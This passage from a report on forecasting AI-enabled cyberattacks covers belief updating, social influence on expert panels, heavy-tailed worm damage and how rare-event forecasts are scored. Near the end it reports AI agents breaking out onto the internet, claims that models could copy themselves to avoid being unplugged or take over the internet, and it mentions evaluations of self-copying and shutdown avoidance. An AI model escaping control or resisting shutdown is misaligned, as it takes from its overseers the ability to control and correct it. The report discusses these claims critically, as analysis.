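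Other forecasters moved in the same directions. FutureSearch reports that among the forecasters it follows, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, while everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who rely on the same METR data will move together when it changes. "Everyone who updated" also excludes anyone who reconsidered and kept the same date.

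A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecasts less uncertain. It replied that uncertainty should fall on average but could easily rise, especially if progress turned out to be slow. This answer is consistent with the theorem. In a later update in 2026, the project moved its dates slightly earlier again and was "somewhat more confident" in them. If every update included the 10th and 90th percentiles as well as the median, readers could check whether changes of this size were reasonable.

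### Two comparisons that do not measure updating

OpenAI announced its o3 model while AI Digest's survey was still open. Binksmith and colleagues compared forecasts from before and after the announcement and found the later ones "generally more bullish". But different people made the two sets of forecasts, so the averages could differ even if nobody had changed their mind. Some later respondents may have come to the survey because they were excited about o3, and they might have given equally high forecasts before the announcement.

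The o3 announcement must have had some effect on forecasts for the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, because the best score rose from 2% to a reported 24%, already above the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. But comparing the earlier and later groups can't show how far any individual moved. The comparison is even less informative for Cybench, because o3 had no public score on it and later respondents had to infer its hacking ability from its other results. AI Digest could have measured the change easily by asking the earlier respondents for a second forecast after the announcement.

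Halstead and Righetti went back to the worm survey's respondents for a second wave in December 2025 and January 2026, partly to let them take account of an Anthropic report on cyber misuse of its models. But they also extended the forecast period from three months to 12. If the risk is constant, an expert who gave an attack a 5% chance in three months should give it about 19% in a year (1 − 0.95⁴), so her forecast would almost quadruple even if her beliefs hadn't changed.

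The number of experts also fell from eight to four. Suppose the eight experts' forecasts were 2%, 4%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%, with a median of 15%. If only those who said 10%, 30%, 40% and 60% returned and gave the same answers, the median would rise to 35%. The number of superforecasters stayed at 13, but the change of period affected their forecasts too. Halstead and Righetti had good reasons for using the longer period, since they wanted to estimate yearly risk, but they could have kept one question unchanged to measure how much people had changed their forecasts.

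### A panel that answered the same question twice

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 is a better measure. It repeated a question from the first survey, nine months earlier, about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. The question's scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

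Since the same people answered the same question, these figures show that some of them changed their minds. Some changed more than the averages suggest, as 15% of participants raised their answers by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. The figures don't show what caused the changes. The gap between the two groups halved, which could mean that both had seen the same evidence or that some people had moved towards others' opinions.

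The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as they do. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute did not publish earlier answers to this question alongside them, so these dates show what the panel believes but not how far it has moved. They also assume that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists at some point before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which experts give AGI a 50% chance is probably in the late 2050s. (It is the date by which the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%, and experts put 75% at 2065.)

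The panel's shorter-term forecasts don't fit together well. When the survey opened, AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert didn't expect that until 2030. Experts may have expected progress to slow, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. An organiser could show each expert the date their first answer implies and ask whether they still agree with their second.

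Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. People who answered after that had much better information than those who answered earlier, as also happened in AI Digest's survey.

### Writing down the revision in advance

Linked short-term questions also provide the most direct check on an expert's updating, because she has said in advance how each result would change her forecast. Suppose a developer is about to publish a new hacking test. The expert thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious attack next year. She gives the model a 12% chance of passing the test, and says she would raise her forecast to 25% if it passes and lower it to 8% if it fails. These answers are coherent because the average of 25% and 8%, weighted by the chance of each result, is about 10%.

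The model passes, and she now says 45%. Her earlier answer implied a likelihood ratio of 3, while the new one implies 7.4. The organiser can ask her why. She may have learned something else that week, the result may have been more impressive than a bare pass, or she may have overreacted. The new answer could still be the better one, since it is hard to imagine a result in detail before seeing it. But if most of a panel repeatedly updates by more than its conditional forecasts implied, the organiser has good reason to suspect overreaction.

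To compare forecasts made before and after a result, the same people have to answer a question with the same wording and deadline, and the second round should follow soon after the result. It also helps to include a question unrelated to the result. If an expert also raises her forecast of losses from romance scams after seeing a new hacking score, her general mood has probably changed along with her view of the evidence.

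## Telling evidence from social pressure

The narrowing gap between experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel could reflect shared evidence or social influence. This matters because ten experts who reach the same forecast separately give an organiser much more information than ten who reach it by watching each other.

### Two reasons for following others

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes informational from normative influence. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, for instance to avoid ridicule. An analyst who raises her forecast because a colleague has investigated more attacks than she has is responding to informational influence,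 but if she raises it because he would otherwise think her naive, the influence is normative. The two usually occur together and can lead to the same forecast.

Informational influence can mislead a group even if everyone is honest and reasons well. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published models of this in 1992. Suppose experts announce in turn whether AI has already made a certain kind of attack possible. At first they consider yes and no equally likely. Each then gets one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. The first two say yes. The third expert's evidence points to no, but it cancels out only one of the two yeses, so she still thinks yes is 70% likely and says so. Everyone after her is in the same position and says yes whatever their own evidence, a pattern called an information cascade.

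When ten experts in a row say yes, only the first two announcements carry any information, so the correct odds are 5.4 to 1, or 84%. Ten independent yeses would justify odds of about 4,800 to 1. Under these assumptions, cascades lead to the wrong answer about 16% of the time, and adding more experts doesn't help. If 11 experts answered privately instead, the majority would be wrong 8% of the time. With 21 experts, it would be wrong about 3% of the time.

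Asking for probabilities also helps. The second expert would say 84% if her evidence agreed with the first expert's and 50% if it didn't, so the third could work out what she had seen. Real experts can rarely make such exact inferences about each other, so it is safer to collect their first answers privately.

### When deferring to peers is rational

Following others is often sensible. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities, then those current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, and so on. They don't have to show each other their evidence, because each person's figure already reflects some of it. Real experts start from different assumptions and make mistakes, so the theorem doesn't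 mean they must agree, but it explains why a colleague's forecast can be a reason to change one's own.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight a peer's opinion deserves when those assumptions fail. David Christensen imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, he argues, each should become much less sure of their own answer. Thomas Kelly has defended the opposing view that the original evidence still matters, so someone who weighed it correctly need not give way just because a peer weighed it badly. Kelly's view is hard to use in a panel because both sides usually think they weighed the evidence correctly. An organiser cannot check this in advance, so some movement towards the group is a reasonable default.

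How far a panellist should move toward a group's view depends on where the group's opinions came from. Suppose she gives a claim a 10% chance, and then ten experts tell her it is true. If each had run a separate test with a likelihood ratio of 2, she should move to 99%. If all ten are repeating one laboratory's report, there has been only one such test, and she should move to 18%. The ten experts may still add something, since any of them could have noticed a fault in the laboratory's methods. But this only helps her interpret the one test, and she shouldn't count it as nine more.

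### Experiments on conformity

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955) describes experiments in which Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other people in the room were working for Asch, and in 12 of 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Students went along with it in about 37% of those rounds, although people judging alone almost never made such mistakes.

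Deutsch and Gerard repeated the experiment with 101 students and varied the conditions. Each student judged two series of 18 lines and had 24 chances to repeat an error made by the group.

| Condition | Average number of errors that followed the group |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
| Anonymous | 5.9 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on a pad and erasing it each time | 3.9 |
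| Anonymous, after writing an answer on a sheet that nobody collected | 1.4 |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on a signed sheet to hand in | 1.4 |

Anonymity reduced conformity only a little, but some students didn't understand that they were anonymous, and it might have done more if they had. Some of the remaining errors probably occurred because students treated the others' answers as evidence. A student who disagrees with three other people has some reason to doubt what she sees.

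The prize more than doubled the number of errors, even though it rewarded only accuracy. Seven of the 15 students in the prize condition mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, while nobody in the comparison group did. Deutsch and Gerard therefore attribute the increase to normative influence. Students may also have trusted the others more because everyone had a reason to try hard. Either way, an organiser who wants independent answers should be wary of paying a bonus to the panel as a whole.

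Writing an answer down first had the largest effect, which is a strong argument for collecting private estimates before a discussion. But commitment to a written answer could also make an expert slower to accept a good correction, like the one that led a participant in the reef study to change 60 starfish to 0.6. Deutsch and Gerard's experiment couldn't detect this, because they counted only the times when students followed the group into an error.

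### Sharing estimates of uncertain quantities

Forecasting is much harder than comparing lines, and other people's answers are more useful when nobody can see the truth. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. Between answers, they saw the average estimate of their group of 12, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. They earned money only for being close to the truth, so they had no financial reason to agree.

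When students saw each other's estimates, their answers became much less spread out, but the group's accuracy did not improve significantly. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident.

An invented example shows how these effects fit together. Three experts estimate the number of attacks on hospitals as 10, 20 and 60, and the true number is 40. After seeing each other's answers, they say 25, 30 and 35. For squared errors, the following always holds:

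error of the group's average + spread of the answers = average error of the individuals

The exchange reduces the forecasters' average squared error from 567 (100 + 467) to 117 (100 + 17). Their individual forecasts have improved a great deal, so they have some reason to feel more confident, but the group's average is still 30. An official who reads the final answers sees a narrow range that excludes the true value, which the original range included.

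The group's error did fall slightly in the Zurich experiment, mainly when students saw the average, but Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to coincidence. Most students had guessed too low, while a few huge guesses made the averages far too high, so seeing the average drew most guesses upward, toward the true figure. For the population density of Switzerland, the true figure was 184 people per square kilometre, the average guess was 2,644 and the median was 130. Even without discussion, the choice of which summary to show can change a panel's forecasts.

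Other groups have improved by sharing estimates. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested 13 groups of 40 people. Each person saw the average answer of four others and could revise their own twice. The error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and 12 of the 13 groups improved. In eight comparison groups that revised without seeing others' answers, the error hardly changed (0.69 to 0.68). The gain seems to have come from people with worse first answers revising more, which gave the more accurate people more influence.

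Even here, the spread of answers fell by 43% while the error fell by only 11%. As in Zurich, anyone who judged a group's reliability by how closely its members agreed would have been misled.

In another 13 groups, everyone saw one central person's estimate. When that estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. A panel's accuracy can likewise improve or worsen if its most famous member speaks first.

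Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people to explain why results on social influence conflict. Giving some people more influence than others tended to help when the first estimates included a few enormous ones, and to hurt when they didn't. Enormous guesses raise a plain average, while an influential person picked at random probably didn't make one of them. Estimates of financial losses from cyberattacks often include a few enormous values, although using the median is a simpler solution.

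Discussion has unpredictable effects too. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) put 4,000 people into 200 groups of 20. Half the groups exchanged only numbers, as in a Delphi exercise where no one gives reasons, and the other half talked in a chat room for three minutes. The average estimate became more accurate in 45% of the numbers-only groups and 54% of the chat groups, and neither figure is clearly different from chance. Discussion helped in 69% of cases when most people's initial estimates were on the same side of the group average as the truth, but in only 40% when most were on the other side. Groups also tended to follow whoever sent the most messages, though talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. An organiser can't know in advance which side of the average the truth is on, but a facilitator can stop one person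 from dominating the discussion.

Most of these participants were recruited online or from a student pool and had minutes to answer, so experts who spend weeks on a question may behave differently. Still, many of the participants moved towards each other without hearing any arguments. Delphi panelists usually see the group's answers and reasons together, so convergence by itself doesn't show that the reasons persuaded anyone.

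### Long arguments that changed few minds

Two projects on risks to humanity had the opposite result: participants argued a lot but changed their views very little. The first was the 2022 tournament whose accuracy results appear earlier in this report. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, forecasters went through four stages over four months, with incentives to write explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views.

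They point out that this would be puzzling if participants were updating by Bayes' rule. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being proved wrong. Consistent with that, the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. This kind of mistake can lead people to conform to a consensus that doesn't exist. An organiser can correct it by publishing the median of the private answers.

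The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of only about 1.2 and 0.75.

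Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so the arguments don't account for all of the change.

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether an evaluation group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

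Social pressure could have been present even though the two groups didn't converge, since loyalty to one's own side would also keep them apart. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to be informational influence, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but they can't rule out normative influence. The project recruited people because they disagreed strongly and asked them about an event on which they may never get feedback, so experts forecasting next year's cyberattacks might be easier to persuade.

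### An experiment with four groups

An organiser can separate the effect of evidence from the effect of other people's opinions by varying which of the two each expert sees. Suppose 200 experts privately estimate the chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a large port by the end of 2028, and their estimates average 10%. The organiser randomly divides them into four groups of 50. One group reads a new test report, another sees that an earlier panel's median estimate was 30%, a third gets both, and the last gets neither. Everyone then answers again in private.

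| What the group saw | First average | Second average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 11% | +1 |
| Evidence only | 10% | 16% | +6 |
| Median only | 10% | 18% | +8 |
| Both | 10% | 20% | +10 |

The group that saw neither the evidence nor the median controls for how much people change their answers just from thinking again, which was one point. Beyond that point, the evidence alone adds 5 points and the median alone adds 7. But the median adds only 4 points for people who have also read the evidence (20% against 16%). This 3-point drop suggests that people partly used the median as a substitute for evidence they hadn't seen, which is informational influence.

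The other 4 points are harder to interpret. People may have wanted to fit in, or they may have thought the earlier panel had read the report more carefully or knew something that wasn't in it. The organiser could repeat the "both" condition and tell half the experts that their colleagues will see their names beside their answers. If named experts end up closer to 30% than anonymous ones, normative influence becomes more likely.

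The median has to be real, because experts who discovered that the organiser had invented it might stop trusting the exercise. If two earlier panels gave different medians, the organiser could show one to half the experts and the other to the rest, and say truthfully where each came from.

This design needs a lot of people. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 2.8, so it could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 350 experts per group, for a total four times the starting size of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. A smaller panel can improve its chances of detecting the difference by having each expert go through all four conditions on different questions. Lorenz and colleagues similarly put every group through all three of their conditions.

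### Weight on advice

A common measure of how far someone moved towards others is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

An expert who starts at 10%, sees a median of 30% and ends at 15% has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the median, which is a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the median, and 1 means she adopted it. A negative weight means she moved away from it, and the measure is undefined if her first answer already equalled the median. In the 2017 experiment by Becker and colleagues, about five-sixths of first revisions had a weight between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.37. Among second revisions in that range, the average was 0.26.

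The choice of scale matters for small probabilities. A forecaster who moves from 1% to 10% after seeing a median of 20% has a weight of 0.47 in percentage points but 0.75 in log odds. The organiser should choose the scale before seeing the answers.

The right weight on others' forecasts depends on what the others know, so a high weight doesn't prove conformity. If nine colleagues are as well informed as the expert and their errors are independent of hers and of each other's, she should give their average a weight of 0.9. If all nine rely on one report that she hasn't read and that is about as informative as her own evidence, the weight should be about 0.5. If she had already read that report, the weight should be close to 0. The average of 0.37 would be too low in the first case and too high in the last.

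### Other tests

Simpler checks can fit into an ordinary panel, but a result that looks like social pressure often has another explanation.

| Test | Possible sign of pressure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect private answers before the discussion | Answers bunch together only afterwards | Someone shared good evidence |
| Compare named and anonymous answers | Named answers are closer to the group's | People check their work more carefully when their name is on it |
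| Show the reasons, then add the median | The median moves people who already know the reasons | The median reflects evidence that nobody wrote down |
| Remove the names of sources | A claim persuades fewer people without a famous name | A good record is a legitimate reason for trust |
| Ask privately again some weeks later | People go back to their first answers | They have forgotten the argument, or the news has changed |
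| Ask which fact changed the estimate | The expert can't name one | She has a sound judgement that she finds hard to put into words |

The tests can also miss social pressure. Experts' private first answers may not be independent, because they could have spent months reading the same posts and talking to the same colleagues before the panel began. Asking again later relies on the claim in the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* that informational influence normally changes people's private beliefs. But someone who first agreed to fit in may also have come to believe the answer by the time the organiser asks again.

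Asking experts which fact changed their estimate takes little time and is usually worthwhile, but they can invent a respectable reason afterwards. The organiser can check whether the fact was new to the expert and whether the expert had said in advance how much such a fact would change her estimate. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests also asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against a risk. An expert who gives 20% and calls the evidence weak on both sides has little with which to defend her estimate when colleagues disagree. Students in the line experiment likewise followed the group more when they had to judge the lines from memory.

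When ten experts may be relying on one report, the organiser can have each of them list the main sources behind their estimate and trace those sources to their origins. If eight of the ten depend on the same laboratory's results, the organiser can ask them what their estimates would be if those results were wrong. If the group's median then falls from 30% to 12%, the original forecast depended heavily on one laboratory, even though ten experts contributed to it.

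### Pressures on cybersecurity experts

The commercial interests of security and AI companies, among other pressures, encourage alarm in this field. Experts can also feel pressure to appear calm, because many security professionals have heard years of exaggerated sales claims and may lose respect for a colleague who seems to believe the latest one. Loyalty to an employer can encourage either alarm or calm.

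If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning itself has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The same is true of a dismissal from someone who dismisses every such warning. Either speaker may still be sincere and right, so the listener should ignore the fact that they spoke and look at the evidence they gave.

*Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports that three well-known figures predicted in March that attackers would have a large advantage for the next two or three years. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, said AI might produce exploits as powerful as EternalBlue, the leaked tool behind WannaCry and NotPetya, within a year. His forecast is close to usable because it has a deadline and a rough standard. He cited a flaw that AI had found in the Linux kernel after people had missed it for years,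 and thousands of other flaws that AI companies had not had time to verify or fix. Both are evidence about finding flaws, but his forecast was about exploiting them, which he said had not yet taken off. Outsiders also couldn't examine the thousands of unpublished flaws.

Eleven days later, Anthropic published its results for Claude Mythos Preview. They showed a large improvement in writing exploits, but no published example met the worm survey's definition of an elite exploit. Stamos's forecast therefore looks more plausible than it did from the public evidence in March, but it isn't settled yet.

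Kevin Mandia, who founded the AI security company Armadin, told Otto that the company's AI agents could evade security software in under an hour. This is relevant evidence, but hard to weigh without knowing how many attempts the agents made and against which defences. His prediction of "a perfect storm for offense" can't be scored.

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collected replies to alarm in September, after several companies' AI agents had broken out onto the open internet. A former Anthropic employee had said that people could not unplug advanced models because the models would copy themselves to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, answered that there was "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models running in the wild, because they need machines that exist almost only in data centres. His evidence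 is specific and checkable, and it counts heavily against a model spreading across ordinary computers. It is weaker against a model getting access to another data centre, and it doesn't apply to smaller models. It therefore doesn't justify a forecast of zero, which would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score if he were wrong.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei didn't explain how the attack would work, last or escape the police. Martin is right that readers can't give much weight to a claim without those steps. But a missing explanation doesn't show that the attack is impossible, and Amodei may have seen results that outsiders haven't.

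Matt Hartman, a former US cybersecurity official, said companies could manage harmful AI behaviour by monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual activity. These measures are reasons to think the risk can be controlled, but a forecaster also has to estimate whether companies will use them and how well the measures will work.

The March and September statements conflict less than their tone suggests. Someone can believe both that criminals will have two very good years and that no AI system will take over the internet. Labels such as "doomer" make it harder to hold both views, because they encourage people to accept or reject a whole set of claims together. An organiser can reduce this problem by asking about each claim separately and keeping such labels out of the briefing.

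Embargoed evidence is the hardest case for all of the tests. Researchers often have to keep a flaw secret until the software's maintainers have fixed it, and staff at AI companies can't discuss unreleased models. An expert who raises her forecast and won't say why may be conforming, or may have signed a confidentiality agreement. The organiser can ask her for two forecasts, one using only public information and one using everything she knows. The difference shows how much the secret evidence changes her forecast, although nobody else can check whether the change is justified. If several panellists report similar differences, they may at least be able to say whether they all saw the same document.

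## Questions about rare and very large attacks

Experts who forecast very large cyberattacks have few past cases to reason from, and anyone judging their forecasts will have few outcomes to score them against. These forecasts still matter, because a small change in the estimated chance of an enormous attack can outweigh everything else in a calculation of expected damage.

### The historical rate

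Halstead and Righetti count two data-destroying worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, that did at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025. That is a rate of about 13% a year, but with only two events, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 1.5 to 45 worms a century. If such worms struck at random 45 times a century on average, a 16-year period would contain two or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and if they struck 1.5 times a century, it would contain two or more only 2.5% of the time.

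Even this interval assumes that the two worms were independent, but both struck in 2017 using exploits from the same leak. If they count as one event, the estimate falls to about 6% a year and the interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 35 events a century. An estimate of past damage should include both worms, but a forecaster estimating how often the conditions for a major worm arise should count the leak once, then estimate separately how many worms would follow the next one. Counting leaks suits forecasts about AI better, because a freely available model that could write such exploits would have much the same effect as repeated leaks.

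The eight years without a major worm after 2017 provide little evidence about whether the danger has fallen. At the historical rate, a gap that long would occur more than a third of the time.

The worm survey used a damage threshold of $10 billion, and NotPetya's cost is too uncertain to tell whether it reached that threshold. One academic study implies $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. Halstead and Righetti get about $17 billion when they adjust for victims that the study left out, but only $2.6 billion when they start from a Ukrainian minister's estimate of his country's losses. They prefer the higher figures. So either one worm has reached $10 billion or none has, and the 13% rate applies only to the lower threshold of $1 billion.

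### Why the largest attacks dominate the average

Damage from worms is probably heavy-tailed, which means that extremely large values are rare but still common enough to have a big effect on the average. For example, NotPetya did about ten times as much damage as WannaCry, so it accounts for about 90% of their combined damage.

Worms produce such differences because they spread exponentially. Suppose a worm starts on one computer and the number infected doubles every hour. It will have infected about 1,000 computers if defenders stop it after ten hours, and about a million if they take 20. Small accidents can therefore have enormous consequences. For example, an accidental kill switch halted WannaCry after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of the two 2017 worms could have done around $100 billion of damage.

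If attacks that do ten times as much damage are exactly ten times as rare, both sizes contribute equally to expected damage. If they are less than ten times as rare, the larger attacks contribute more.

The worm survey's answers are a striking example. Respondents divided their probability among ranges, or bins, of total damage from data-destroying worms in 2026, assuming no further AI progress. The median expert gave 20% to damage between $100 million and $1 billion, and 0.095% to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Taking $300 million and $3 trillion as typical values, the contributions to expected damage are:

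- 0.2 × $300 million = $60 million
- 0.00095 × $3 trillion = $2.85 billion

The second bin is about 210 times less likely than the first, but its damage is 10,000 times as large, so it contributes about 48 times as much to expected damage. The median superforecaster gave the two bins probabilities of 35% and 0.1%, which makes the second bin's contribution about 29 times as large as the first's.

The total therefore depends heavily on a probability that few people can estimate well. If an expert had given the trillion-dollar bin 0.01% instead of 0.095%, its contribution would have fallen from $2.85 billion to $0.3 billion. If the survey form had accepted only whole percentages and the expert had rounded up to 1%, the bin would have contributed $30 billion, twice the median expert's entire expected damage of about $15 billion.

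### Are the survey's totals plausible?

Halstead and Righetti calculated each respondent's expected damage from the bins and let respondents change the result if it didn't match their beliefs. They consider the resulting medians, about $15 billion for experts and $10 billion for superforecasters, implausible given a historical average on the order of $1 billion a year. The historical figure leaves out worms that did less than $1 billion of damage, but those smaller worms are unlikely to explain the gap, because in a heavy-tailed distribution the largest attacks account for most of the damage.

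But heavy tails also weaken the comparison with history. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a worm that does $500 billion of damage. That risk adds $5 billion a year to expected damage, but there is an 85% chance that 16 years will pass without such a worm. The historical average would then be far too low, and forecasters could not tell this from the record.

A better reason to doubt the totals is that trillion-dollar damage may not be achievable. The insurer Lloyd's modelled extreme worm attacks in 2019, and its worst scenario cost $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion as a rough upper bound. If that bound is right, worst-case worms alone would cause an average of $15 billion in damage a year only if one struck about once a decade.

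The same respondents' answers to another question imply much less damage. The median expert gave about a 12% chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026. Assuming that such a worm would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, Halstead and Righetti calculate expected damage of $2.4 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $470 million to $12 billion. For superforecasters they get about $1 billion. The $2.4 billion figure is lower than the $15 billion one partly because it counts only the first major worm and excludes any damage above $100 billion, while the bins go up to $10 trillion. If organisers find such a gap while a survey is still open, they could ask each expert to describe an attack that would fall in the top bin. An expert who can't think of one might want to lower the probability they gave that bin.

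### Why scoring barely helps

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts of rare events too, but the reward is so small that it takes a very long time to distinguish from luck. Suppose many independent attacks each have a true probability of 1%. One forecaster correctly says 1% every time and another says 0.1%. The table shows their penalties on a single question.

| Rule and outcome | Says 1% | Says 0.1% |
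|---|---|---|
| Brier, no attack | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Brier, attack | 0.9801 | 0.998001 |
| Logarithmic, no attack | 0.01005 | 0.00100 |
| Logarithmic, attack | 4.605 | 6.908 |

Under the Brier score, the better forecaster does worse by 0.000099 when there is no attack and better by 0.017901 when there is one. Her average advantage is:

0.01 × 0.017901 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081

This advantage varies a lot from question to question. Its standard deviation is the difference between its two possible values, 0.018, times √(0.01 × 0.99), which gives 0.00179. That is 22 times the average advantage.

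Over *n* questions, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by √*n*. For the average advantage to be 1.96 standard errors above zero, which gives the better forecaster about a 97.5% chance of being ahead, we need:

*n* = (1.96 × standard deviation / average advantage)²

For the Brier score, this is (1.96 × 0.00179 / 0.000081)², or roughly 2,000 questions. For the logarithmic score, the average advantage is 0.0141 and the standard deviation is 0.230, which gives roughly 1,000 questions. The logarithmic score needs fewer because it penalises the 0.1% forecast much more heavily when an attack happens. Neither number is realistic for major cyberattacks, especially since one leak can cause several attacks at once, so the questions wouldn't be independent.

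With a realistic number of questions, the worse forecaster usually scores better. There is a 61% chance that none of 50 such attacks will happen. In that case, the forecaster who said 0.1% does better under both scoring rules, and one who said 0% would do better still.

The smaller the probabilities, the more questions it takes to tell forecasters apart by their scores. If the true probability is 0.1%, it takes about 19,000 questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 0.1% from one who says 0.01% by Brier score. The median expert's forecast for trillion-dollar damage was 0.095%, which is in this range, so nobody could use scores to find out whether it should have been ten times lower.

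*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks, because feedback is slow and short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find. Large cyberattacks are less extreme than human extinction, and smaller attacks provide some feedback. But a good record of forecasting attacks costing $10 million doesn't show that someone understands what would allow an attack to cost $100 billion.

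### Odds scales and familiar risks

The format of a question can greatly change the answer. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites an experiment the institute published in 2023. When members of the public gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they filled in the blank in "1 in X", after seeing examples of other probabilities, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

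This is strong evidence that many people don't have a stable probability in mind for such an event. It is weaker evidence for using odds, because the people who answered in odds also saw a list of examples, ranging from a coin toss to the 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become US president. Several of the examples were very unlikely, so the list may have lowered people's answers whatever the format. A better experiment would randomly assign people to percentages or odds, and separately randomize who sees the examples.

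The experiment also does not show which answer is closer to the truth. An organiser could test this by asking experts to estimate small frequencies that are already known. For example, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1 in 100 of the flaws published in 2025. If experts were more accurate with odds, both for frequencies like this and for much rarer ones, that would be a good reason to use odds for questions with no known answer.

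Cybersecurity experts may also be less sensitive to format than the public, since many have thought about these risks before. But that doesn't mean they have practice estimating tiny probabilities. Connacher Murphy, one of the panel's researchers, replied to Bouchard that the institute was building tests of such effects into the panel.

Until there is better evidence, a sensible form would accept both formats and immediately show each answer in the other format. An expert who types 0.1% would also see "1 in 1,000". Games of chance are useful comparisons because their probabilities are exact and have nothing to do with cyberattacks. The chance of a fair coin landing heads seven times in a row is 1 in 128, ten times in a row about 1 in 1,000, and 20 times in a row about 1 in a million. The examples should cover the whole range of plausible answers, so that they don't all bias experts in the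 same direction.

### Chains of conditional questions

An organiser can also ask for several larger probabilities instead of one tiny one. Suppose the question is whether a worm will do over $100 billion of damage next year. An expert gives a 20% chance that a suitable exploit becomes widely available. If it does, she gives a 30% chance that someone uses it in a data-destroying worm before most users install the fix. If that happens, she gives a 5% chance that the damage exceeds $100 billion. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.3%.

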